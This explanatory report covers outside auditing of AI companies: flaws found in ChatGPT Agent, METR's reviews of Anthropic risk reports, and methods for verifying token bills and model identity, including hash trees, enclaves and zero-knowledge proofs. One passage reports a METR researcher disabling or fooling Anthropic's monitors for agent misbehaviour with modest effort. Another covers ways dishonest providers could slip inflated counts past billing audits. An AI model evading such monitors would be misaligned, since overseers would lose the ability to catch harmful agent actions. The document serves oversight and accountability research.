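The effect of outside testing is easiest to see when a tester finds a specific flaw and the company fixes it. In September 2025, OpenAI said that testers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

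Even without a comparison group, it is reasonable to conclude that the CAISI report caused the first of these repairs. The flaws were new to OpenAI, and its staff would be very unlikely to have found and fixed both on the same day by chance. Only OpenAI has reported how quickly it acted, but it published details that the testers could have contradicted.

Broader findings are harder to follow up. As part of METR's review of four AI companies in early 2026, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that watches for severe misbehaviour by AI agents. According to METR's progress report, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The report does not cover what Anthropic did about this weakness. METR also judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher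 almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. A company might therefore reasonably decide that other repairs were more urgent.

### Edits to risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports left a clearer record. Twice in the first half of 2026, METR published two versions of a review, one of the report as it stood and one of the report as Anthropic was expected to revise it. Its March review of the sabotage report covers drafts dated 11 February and 3 March.

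The second case, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, shows which objection led to a change. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher. Five did not choose the lowest answer at first, so staff followed up with them. The report counted a missing answer from one of these five as a "no". METR objected to this, but dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence in the report.

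Even with the correction, the survey would have a larger problem, because its lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each saw a 45% chance would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who saw a 1% chance. METR also thought that the survey's title and framing might have nudged employees towards the reassuring answer. It recommended adding a "very unlikely" option, surveying more people and wording the questions more neutrally. These objections remained in the updated review.

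The review's only documented effect was to make one sentence more accurate. METR accepted the report's conclusion anyway, so the review gave Anthropic no reason to change its plans for the model.

Some of METR's other advice resembles what Anthropic did later. In the spring, METR had argued that AI could dangerously speed up research long before it replaced all the researchers, and that Anthropic should track earlier signs of faster progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on a new threshold for automated AI research and cites leading indicators of acceleration. METR's review may well have contributed, but a 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy already had a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", so the company could have returned to the idea on its own.

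METR may also have obtained better terms for its own work. In the spring, Anthropic could veto an entire review, and METR said it wanted the company to control only redactions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to older terms that included the veto. Anthropic did not use it, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The notices on METR's two November reviews mention a right to redact non-public information but no veto.

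### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

A more dramatic case followed METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which it should take greater precautions, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" that its models are improving at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

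Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it revised its account several times in filings with the US markets regulator:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already occurred in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **5 November.** METR published its two reports. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.
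- **9 November.** The safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that Anthropic did not consider this model to have met the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain.
- **10 November.** Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic said on 2 November that the threshold was close, three days before METR published anything. This makes it less likely that METR forced the company to admit crossing it, though the last three entries alone might suggest that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted the order of events at the time. After reading METR's report, Cotra also thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, four days before the company said so.

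METR and Anthropic were also answering different questions, so neither statement implies the other. METR's statement concerned models that existed in July, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's determination in November was based on models it had not yet built.

The two organisations were looking at much of the same data, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The share sale gave the company another reason to speak, because a company that misleads investors in the filing for such a sale can face expensive lawsuits. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026)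 reported that the sale was planned for later that month.

METR could still have influenced Anthropic before publishing. Its staff had been questioning Anthropic's researchers since August, and a company may check its own figures more carefully when it knows an outsider will soon comment on them. The order of events is only weak evidence either way. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that METR's work mattered, and that Anthropic had a 95% chance of making its announcement by mid-November if the work mattered and an 80% chance if it did not. The announcement would then raise the chance that METR's work mattered only from 50% to 54%.

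Dated drafts of Anthropic's decision would be much better evidence, because they would show whether anyone changed their mind after reading METR's findings. The public has neither the drafts nor the forecasts the decision was based on. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

It is also unclear what meeting the threshold has changed inside Anthropic. The policy calls for ambitious security research and describes a plan to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats from staff and AI systems. On 10 November Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those on its own.

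METR's reports changed what people outside the company knew and did. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and a committee of the British Parliament demanded the missing evidence. Chan and Huamani noted that most of what the public knew about the risks of AI had come from AI companies.

### Who could see the results, and who could act

| Case | Who could see the results? | Who could act on them? | What changed afterwards? |
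|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Anyone | The companies, and customers who could switch | Errors on darker-skinned women fell by about three-quarters on average |
| Local Law 144 | Anyone, if the employer published | Employers, who had no duty to fix anything; the city, which rarely looked | Few audits appeared; some employers reportedly adopted wider safeguards |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission and a national regulator in full, the public in part | The platforms and the Commission | Platforms promised fixes, with unknown effects |
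| Government tests of ChatGPT Agent | The testers and OpenAI, then the public in summary | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed two flaws within a business day |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR in full, the public in part | Anthropic | Expected corrections to a report, and apparently better terms for METR |

Publishing results was not enough to make an audit effective. New York's audits were available online and had little effect, while private tests of ChatGPT Agent led to repairs almost at once. Legal power was not enough either, because the city could fine employers but rarely did. In the two clearest successes, the auditors found a specific fault in a named product, and the company could fix it easily and had good reason to. *Gender Shades* created that reason through publicity. OpenAI already had one, because the fault could have let strangers take over its customers' computers.

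Hardly any of the documented changes required a company to give up much. IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition is the main exception, and its cause is uncertain. Acting on an audit that found a model too dangerous to release, or research moving too fast, would require a company to give up far more than a day of engineering time. The record so far offers little reason to expect a company to do that on an auditor's advice.

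Public access did matter after the repairs. IBM tested its own new software in 2018 and reported an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women. Six months later, Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The two tests used different photographs, which may explain part of the gap. But outsiders discovered the gap only because they could buy access to the product and test it again. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government's testers can easily do the same for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

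## How can a customer check a count that the provider keeps?

Raji and Buolamwini could retest IBM's face software because they needed only the product's answers as evidence. A bill for an AI model is harder to check, because the provider counts the tokens and the customer often cannot see most of the text being counted.

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The main providers charge for this reasoning as output but show the customer only a summary or nothing, partly to stop rivals from training models on it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request in which the model used 2,624 tokens for reasoning and about 326 for the answer, so the customer could not see nearly 90% of the output on the bill. According to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, one run of OpenAI's o3 model on a reasoning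 benchmark used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A 5% overcount would have added more than $3,000 to that bill.

Customers already dispute what providers measure. Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) reported an estimate of overcharges caused by mistakes, not fraud. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits*, reported a suit over how much use a subscription allows. A federal magistrate judge has let a narrowed case about Anthropic's advertised usage proceed, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading" but did not find that Anthropic had miscounted anything.

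### Why a provider might overcount

Customers who can read every word of an answer may still be unable to tell how many tokens the model used, because the same text can be built from different tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". A model might produce the word as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer then pays twice as much for the same word, while the provider's costs do not change.

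Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A dishonest one could advertise the same model at $5, report twice as many tokens, earn as much per answer and win the customers who compare advertised prices.

A large provider that misreported token counts would risk lawsuits and its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that companies in other industries have cheated despite such risks, as carmakers did with emissions data, and that many smaller AI providers have little reputation to lose. The studies of token counts discussed here simulated dishonest providers and did not accuse real ones.

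One partial remedy is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. A customer could then challenge a split of the text that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In their tests on a small Llama model, a provider using a simple method could overcharge customers by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the model excluded unlikely tokens. These gains depended on a setting that makes the model's choices more random than usual, so disclosure would protect many customers fairly well.

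### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character because customers can count characters without help. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it into tokens. The researchers proved that if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only character-based prices remove the incentive to misreport the split.

The proof has two main steps. The price must depend only on the text, because if two splits of the same text had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of the text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

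To switch to charging by the character, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and an average of one token for every four characters, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters. The provider's average profit margin would stay about the same, but its costs would still depend on tokens, so it would lose money on some answers. In the experiments with the Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable.

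The unprofitable answers tended to be in languages other than English, where each token covers fewer characters. A provider might respond by neglecting those languages. The provider could instead charge more per character for some scripts, since the proof allows different prices for different characters, but customers who write in those scripts might reasonably object.

Charging by the character does not stop a provider from making its model wordier. It also does not let customers check the count for hidden reasoning, because they never see that text.

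### A statistical audit of token bills

If providers keep charging by the token, an auditor can test whether their counts are too high on average. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents an audit that examines a provider's answers one at a time. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, then subtracts the estimate from the reported count. A single difference means little because an honest count can be above or below the average, so the auditor combines the differences into a running score.

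The score starts at 1. After each answer, the auditor multiplies it by

1 + λE,

where E is the reported count minus the estimate and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If the score ever exceeds 20, the auditor flags the provider.

If the provider is honest, E averages zero, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider is also at most 5%, however long the audit continues.

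With a dishonest provider, the score tends to grow. The researchers set λ to 0.07 for the Llama model. If the provider added one token to every answer and there were no random variation, the score would rise by 7% each time and pass 20 after 45 answers. With two extra tokens per answer, it would take 23 answers. In the simulations, which included random variation, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each of three models.

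The audit can use old bills that customers have saved, so a provider cannot avoid detection by reporting honest counts only after it learns of the audit. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities. A company with a secret model would probably give these only to an auditor it trusted, and customers would have to take that auditor's word. If the model's weights are public, a customer with the necessary hardware can run the audit independently.

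### How a tamper-evident log works

A customer who disputes a bill months later also needs to know that the provider has not edited its records since. The provider can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to make later changes detectable.

Suppose a log has four entries, each with a customer's request and the number of tokens billed. The provider hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the two results into a single hash, called the root. In a toy version, the hashes are numbers below 101. The provider combines two of them by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101.

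| Level | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each entry | 12 | 45 | 7 | 88 |
| Hash of each pair | 48 (entries 1 and 2) | | 31 (entries 3 and 4) | |
| Root | 58 | | | |

The provider publishes only the root, 58, and keeps the entries private.

**Proving that an entry is present.** The third customer has a copy of entry 3 and computes its hash, 7. The provider sends two more hashes, 88 and 48, without revealing anyone else's entry. The customer combines 7 with 88 to get 31, then combines 48 with 31 to get 58, which matches the published root. Even in a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

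If the provider deletes entry 2 and rebuilds the tree, 12 and 7 combine to give 85, and 85 and 88 combine to give a new root of 63. Anyone who kept the original root can see that the log has changed. If the provider keeps the old root instead, an auditor who asks for all the entries will find none that matches the 45. A matching replacement would be easy to invent in this toy version, but not with a real hash function.

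Everyone must also have the same root. A provider that gave one root to its customers and another to its auditor could keep a different set of records for each, so it should publish the root where people can compare copies. Public logs of website security certificates use hash trees in much the same way.

A hash tree cannot show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it. If a request used 2,000 tokens and the provider recorded 3,000, the tree will preserve the false number. The tree also cannot show that the provider left an entry out. False entries are the greater danger in billing, because the provider earns more by adding tokens. In compute accounting between rival companies or states, missing entries are more dangerous, since a developer that wants to hide a training run would not record it.

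### How many entries does someone need to check?

The published root commits the provider to its records before it knows which ones anyone will check. An auditor can then pick entries at random and ask for the evidence behind them. If a fraction p of the entries is false, each check has a probability of 1 − p of missing the problem. The probability that k checks find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

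If 1% of entries are false, 300 random checks will find at least one false entry with a probability of about 95%. Cankaya and colleagues give an example for the records of AI data centres in which 0.1% are false and 3,200 checks find at least one with a probability of about 96%. In general, an auditor needs about 3/p checks for 95% confidence, where p is the share of entries that are false. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as informative for a billion entries as for a hundred thousand.

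A customer with ten requests cannot make 300 checks, but 300 customers can each check one request and share the results. This is an advantage of letting every customer check. The checked requests have to be a fair sample, however, because a provider that could predict which customers never look at their bills could overcharge only them.

The formula counts entries regardless of their size. If the only false entry among a million accounts for a quarter of all the tokens billed, checking 3,200 entries at random has only a 0.3% chance of finding it. The auditor can instead pick tokens at random and check the entries they belong to. Ten such picks would have a 94% chance of finding the false entry.

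All these figures assume that a check always recognises a false entry and never rejects a true one. An auditor can come close to that accuracy with visible text, but doing so is much harder with hidden reasoning.

### Counting reasoning that nobody outside can read

CoIn, short for "Counting the Invisible", combines a hash tree with random checks. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and uses software that the auditor has chosen to convert each token and each block into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then builds a hash tree from these lists and gives the auditor the root.

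A customer who doubts a bill can ask for an audit. The auditor requests a sample of the lists, along with the hashes that connect them to the root. If the lists and hashes reproduce the root, the provider committed to those tokens. This catches a provider that reports 3,000 tokens but built a tree for only 2,000.

A provider could also pad the reasoning with 1,000 worthless tokens before building the tree. CoIn therefore uses two small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their blocks and whether the blocks are relevant to the answer. If blocks keep failing these checks, the customer may ask the provider to reveal the original reasoning to justify the charge.

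Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning about medicine, programming, mathematics and general subjects. When fake tokens outnumbered real ones by three to one, the better version of CoIn caught 94.7% of padded answers on average. It caught 40.1% when the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens. They point out that a provider gains less from light padding. But a provider that padded every answer by 10% could still earn a lot from millions of customers.

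CoIn can also wrongly flag honest providers. When its two neural networks were tested separately, the one that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks wrongly rejected about 17%. Real reasoning includes dead ends that contribute little to the answer, so some of it looks like padding. CoIn bases its result on several blocks, which reduces false positives, but an honest provider that is flagged could still have to choose between revealing its reasoning and looking guilty.

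Customers have to trust the auditor's verdict, and the provider has to trust the auditor not to misuse what it sees. Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct hidden reasoning from the material that an auditor receives, and recovered much of the meaning but little of the exact wording. A provider worried about rivals might not want to reveal even that much.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens* proposes a less intrusive approach, in which the auditor estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. The estimate can only be rough, because a model may reason briefly or at length about the same question.

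In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that dishonest providers could get inflated counts past CoIn, the predictive audit and the statistical audit, because all three rely on evidence the provider controls. They suggest a secure enclave that counts the tokens and signs a receipt. This would settle disputes about how the model split visible text into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the provider would also have to prove that the model produced the text the enclave counted.

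### Which model answered?

Even with a correct token count, the bill can be wrong if the provider charged for an expensive model but ran a cheaper one. The cheaper one could be a smaller model or a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that a customer can run without the provider's help. The customer sends the same questions many times to the provider and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the answers position by position. If two answers from the same source agree more often than two answers from different sources, the models may differ. The customer then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and measures the gap again to find out how large a gap could arise by chance.

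With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 questions, the test typically detected altered models 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers measurably different from those of the versions Meta had published.

These results are now dated. A difference also does not prove cheating, because a provider may compress a model openly or configure it badly by mistake. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not learn the results before publication. The researchers published their software and data, so sceptics can repeat the analysis, which is more reassuring than the disclosure alone.

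Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that such tests are much worse at detecting compressed models and partial substitution. They trained programs to tell the original model's answers from those of its compressed copy, and the programs were correct about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test caught compressed versions of some smaller models less than 20% of the time. When the provider of a larger model replaced only a fifth of the model's answers, the test did no better than chance.

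The model's token probabilities are more informative than its text, but many providers disclose few or none of them. Honest providers can also produce slightly different numbers on different hardware. Cai and colleagues asked several services for each model's most likely answer to 100 questions, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. A customer who required identical answers would therefore accuse every service tested, including any honest ones.

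They considered secure enclaves the most robust remedy. On a small model with 64 simultaneous requests, an enclave reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. However, the provider has to agree to use one, and the customer has to trust the chip maker. Cryptographic proofs of which model ran could remove the need for that trust, but they take much more computing.

Customers who buy through a reseller can compare more easily, because they can often test the original company's service too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at lower prices or in countries where the official services are unavailable. The study identified 17 such resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven offerings failed a test that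 identifies models by their style of answering. On a set of medical questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right, while the resellers' versions got about 37%.

Answering style is only supporting evidence of which model ran, and the three resellers may not be typical. But a fall from 84% to 37% matters to a customer whatever the cause. It also matters to anyone who relies on the research papers, since the researchers may have published results about a model they never used.

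Newer work addresses some of these gaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of a reseller's answers came from a substitute model, which is useful when the reseller substitutes only some of them. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) is about auditing whether customers who pay for more reasoning effort receive it.

### How advertisers got outside measurement from Facebook

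Advertisers had a similar problem with Facebook, which both sold advertisements and measured how long people watched them. In September 2016 the company admitted that it had overstated the average viewing time of videos for about two years. It had divided total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, leaving out everyone who stopped sooner.

Suppose 100 people start a video, 40 leave after one second and 60 watch for ten. The total is 640 seconds, so the true average is 6.4 seconds. Under Facebook's method, the average would be 640 divided by 60, or 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. The advertising group Publicis told clients that the real overstatement was probably 60% to 80%.

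A tamper-evident log would not have revealed this mistake, because it was in the formula. Every recorded view could have been genuine and unaltered. To find the mistake, someone outside the company needed to see the formula or measure viewing independently.

Facebook said that the error had not affected its bills, but advertisers argued that it had influenced what they bought. Some of them sued, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. By then it had expanded its work with outside measurement firms and agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council, an industry body that accredits audience measurement. The outside firms still depended partly on data that Facebook supplied, so they could check its calculations more easily than its raw records.

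Pressure from large buyers probably helped. In January 2017 Procter & Gamble, one of the world's biggest advertisers, said it would require the platforms that carried its ads to accept accredited outside measurement by the end of the year. The largest customers of AI companies could make similar demands in their contracts, such as a signed record of every request and the right to have an auditor of their choice inspect how the provider counts hidden tokens. Smaller customers would benefit only if the provider extended the same terms to them or the auditor published its findings.

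## Can outsiders check a claim about a model without seeing the model?

Suppose a bank wants to check its AI provider's claim that the bank is using the same model that passed a particular test. The bank could run the test itself if it had a copy of the model, but most providers would refuse to hand one over. An advanced model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and a thief could misuse the weights. The auditor who wrote the test also has reason to keep the questions secret, because a provider that saw them could train its model on them.

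The bank can still check the claim in two ways. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can run the test and sign the result. Or the provider can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced particular answers. Enclaves need much less computing, but the bank has to trust the hardware.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system of the first kind and built a prototype. The auditor and a regulator begin by agreeing on the questions and the scoring software. The rest works as follows:

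1. The enclave starts from a program whose source code is public, and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a statement that contains a hash of the program and the enclave's public key.
2. The provider and the auditor check the signature and confirm that the hash belongs to the program they expected. The provider then encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
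3. The enclave computes hashes of the weights and the test, runs the test and produces a single overall score. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to those hashes, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When the bank later uses the model, the provider loads the weights into another enclave, which stops unless their hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signature that ties together the question, the answer, the model's hash and the test score.

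If the log records a score of 92 for a model whose hash begins 7f3a, and the signed answer the bank receives includes the same full hash, then the same weights produced the score and the answer. The bank never sees the weights or the test questions.

The bank can also keep the signatures as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car's model had passed its audit. The system would catch honest mistakes too, such as a provider deploying the wrong version.

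The hash in step 1 shows that nobody has altered the enclave's program, but not that the program is safe. Someone still has to check the source code for ways it could leak the weights or report a false score. Because the code is public, the bank can hire its own expert to do this.

#### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable machine without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference from the GPU price arose because this type of enclave could not use a GPU.

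Newer chips remove much of that problem. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished version with GPU enclaves to have about fivefold overhead. In Cai and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, the GPU enclave slowed a small model only slightly.

The prototype used a compressed copy of the model to save memory. The copy answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, which could also take in longer texts. The enclave can sign a statement that the copy came from the original. But a compressed copy might fail at a dangerous task that the original can do, so a reassuring score for the copy would be weak evidence about the model the bank uses.

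#### Whom the bank has to trust

With an enclave, the bank no longer has to take the AI provider's word, but it has to trust the chip maker, whose key every signature depends on, and whoever guards the machine. Amazon had both roles in the prototype. Published attacks have broken the protection of secure enclaves several times. The signature identifies the enclave's software, so once a flaw becomes known, the bank can refuse signatures from the affected version. It would also have to reconsider any results that version had signed.

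Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so the bank could rely on whichever maker it trusts. However, each enclave holds a copy of the secrets. If each of three makers' products has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are broken, which would let someone forge every result, is about 0.01%. The chance that at least one is broken and leaks the weights is about 14%. The bank would probably like this arrangement more than the provider would.

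How secure the hardware needs to be depends on who might attack it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a state with large resources. A bank usually has less to fear from its AI supplier. To fake an attested result, the supplier would have to break into hardware, which is harder and legally riskier than exaggerating in an announcement.

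### Trials with AI companies

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software called PySyft that lets organisations compute with each other's data without seeing it. In 2024 OpenMined tested a GPU enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

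The researcher who wrote the test saw only made-up versions of the model and data, but could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the test software, and the enclave ran it on the stand-ins and shut down after delivering the results. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call and the secrets were not real. The participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

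OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not meet its main goal of protecting assets that really were confidential. OpenMined met that goal in 2026 with Google DeepMind, the auditing organisation AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, with unreleased questions from MLCommons, and the Singapore institute tested it with its own. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

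According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), no model had processed the MLCommons questions before the trial. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. The trial ran on a single Nvidia GPU in Google's cloud, so Google owned both the model and the computer. Previously, outside evaluators had relied mainly on contracts to keep Google from reading their questions. In the trial, they could also rely on hardware from Intel and Nvidia, although the machine was still in Google's possession.

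The trial protected Google and the evaluators from each other. A customer would also need the last step of *Attestable Audits*, in which the live service runs in an enclave and signs its answers. Some of the technology for that step is being developed for other reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read a user's data. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards, which could shorten the negotiations that took up most of the 2024 trial.

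### Proving the computation with mathematics

*NanoZK* (2026) notes that only contracts currently deter a provider from quietly substituting a cheaper model. A zero-knowledge proof would let the customer detect this without trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it cannot later match to different weights. When the model answers a question, the provider's computer generates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can then check the proof by running a program on it and the commitment, question and answer.

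For the bank's claim, the provider would prove that the committed model gave certain answers to the test, and later that the same model wrote the bank's reply. The provider has to run the model on the test questions to make the first proof, so it sees them. A proof therefore keeps the model secret but not the questions, whereas an enclave can keep both secret. An auditor who relied on proofs would need new questions for every test.

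#### Why checking is faster than repeating the calculation

The checking program uses a fact about polynomials, the curves given by formulas such as x³ + 2x + 1, to avoid repeating the whole calculation. Suppose the correct results of four steps are 2, 5, 7 and 1, and a dishonest provider changes the 7 to an 8. A cubic curve can pass through any four points, so each list has its own cubic. The two curves meet only at the three points where the lists agree.

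If the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by 101, each curve has 101 positions. Checking a random position will therefore reveal the difference 98 times out of 101. Real systems use far more positions, so the chance of missing a false step is negligible.

The bank's program checks equations that connect the steps, such as "this number is the product of those two", because the bank does not have the correct curve to compare with. A false record violates at least one equation at almost every position. The provider cannot prepare for the position the program will check, because that position comes from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to.

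Every value the provider reveals for these checks contains a little information about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights by mixing in random numbers.

#### From small models to large ones

Zero-knowledge proofs are old, but making them for neural networks used to be extremely slow. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presented ZkAudit, an early design for using them in audits. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Outsiders can then request calculations, such as a search of the data for copyrighted works, and the company returns each result with a proof. This would answer some questions about training that no test of the finished model could. But ZkAudit worked on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared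 with today's language models.

Later systems produced proofs for language models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that takes about 22 seconds to prove that an answer came from GPT-2. Another system, zkLLM, took less than 15 minutes per answer for models with up to 13 billion weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) described a method that saves work by letting a provider prove facts about its weights once and reuse those proofs for later answers.

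In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to check that nobody has substituted another model or tampered with its replies. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The main figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

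- The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. One commitment covers about 16 million requests.
- One high-end GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, although the text itself is only a few kilobytes.
- The customer can check the proof in about 17 seconds without a GPU.

Making a proof took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. This is far faster than the only earlier proof of the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The speed depends on handling many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests, which takes nearly four minutes, but only 17 per second for a single request. The prototype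 cannot handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, so it would not cover a long contract or a day's work by an AI agent.

A mistake in a proof system could let false proofs through, and Anthropic's AI model Claude helped write this one. The team therefore proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It also wrote a slow checking program and proved it sound in Lean, and this program agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress" and does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working software all match, so people still have to compare them.

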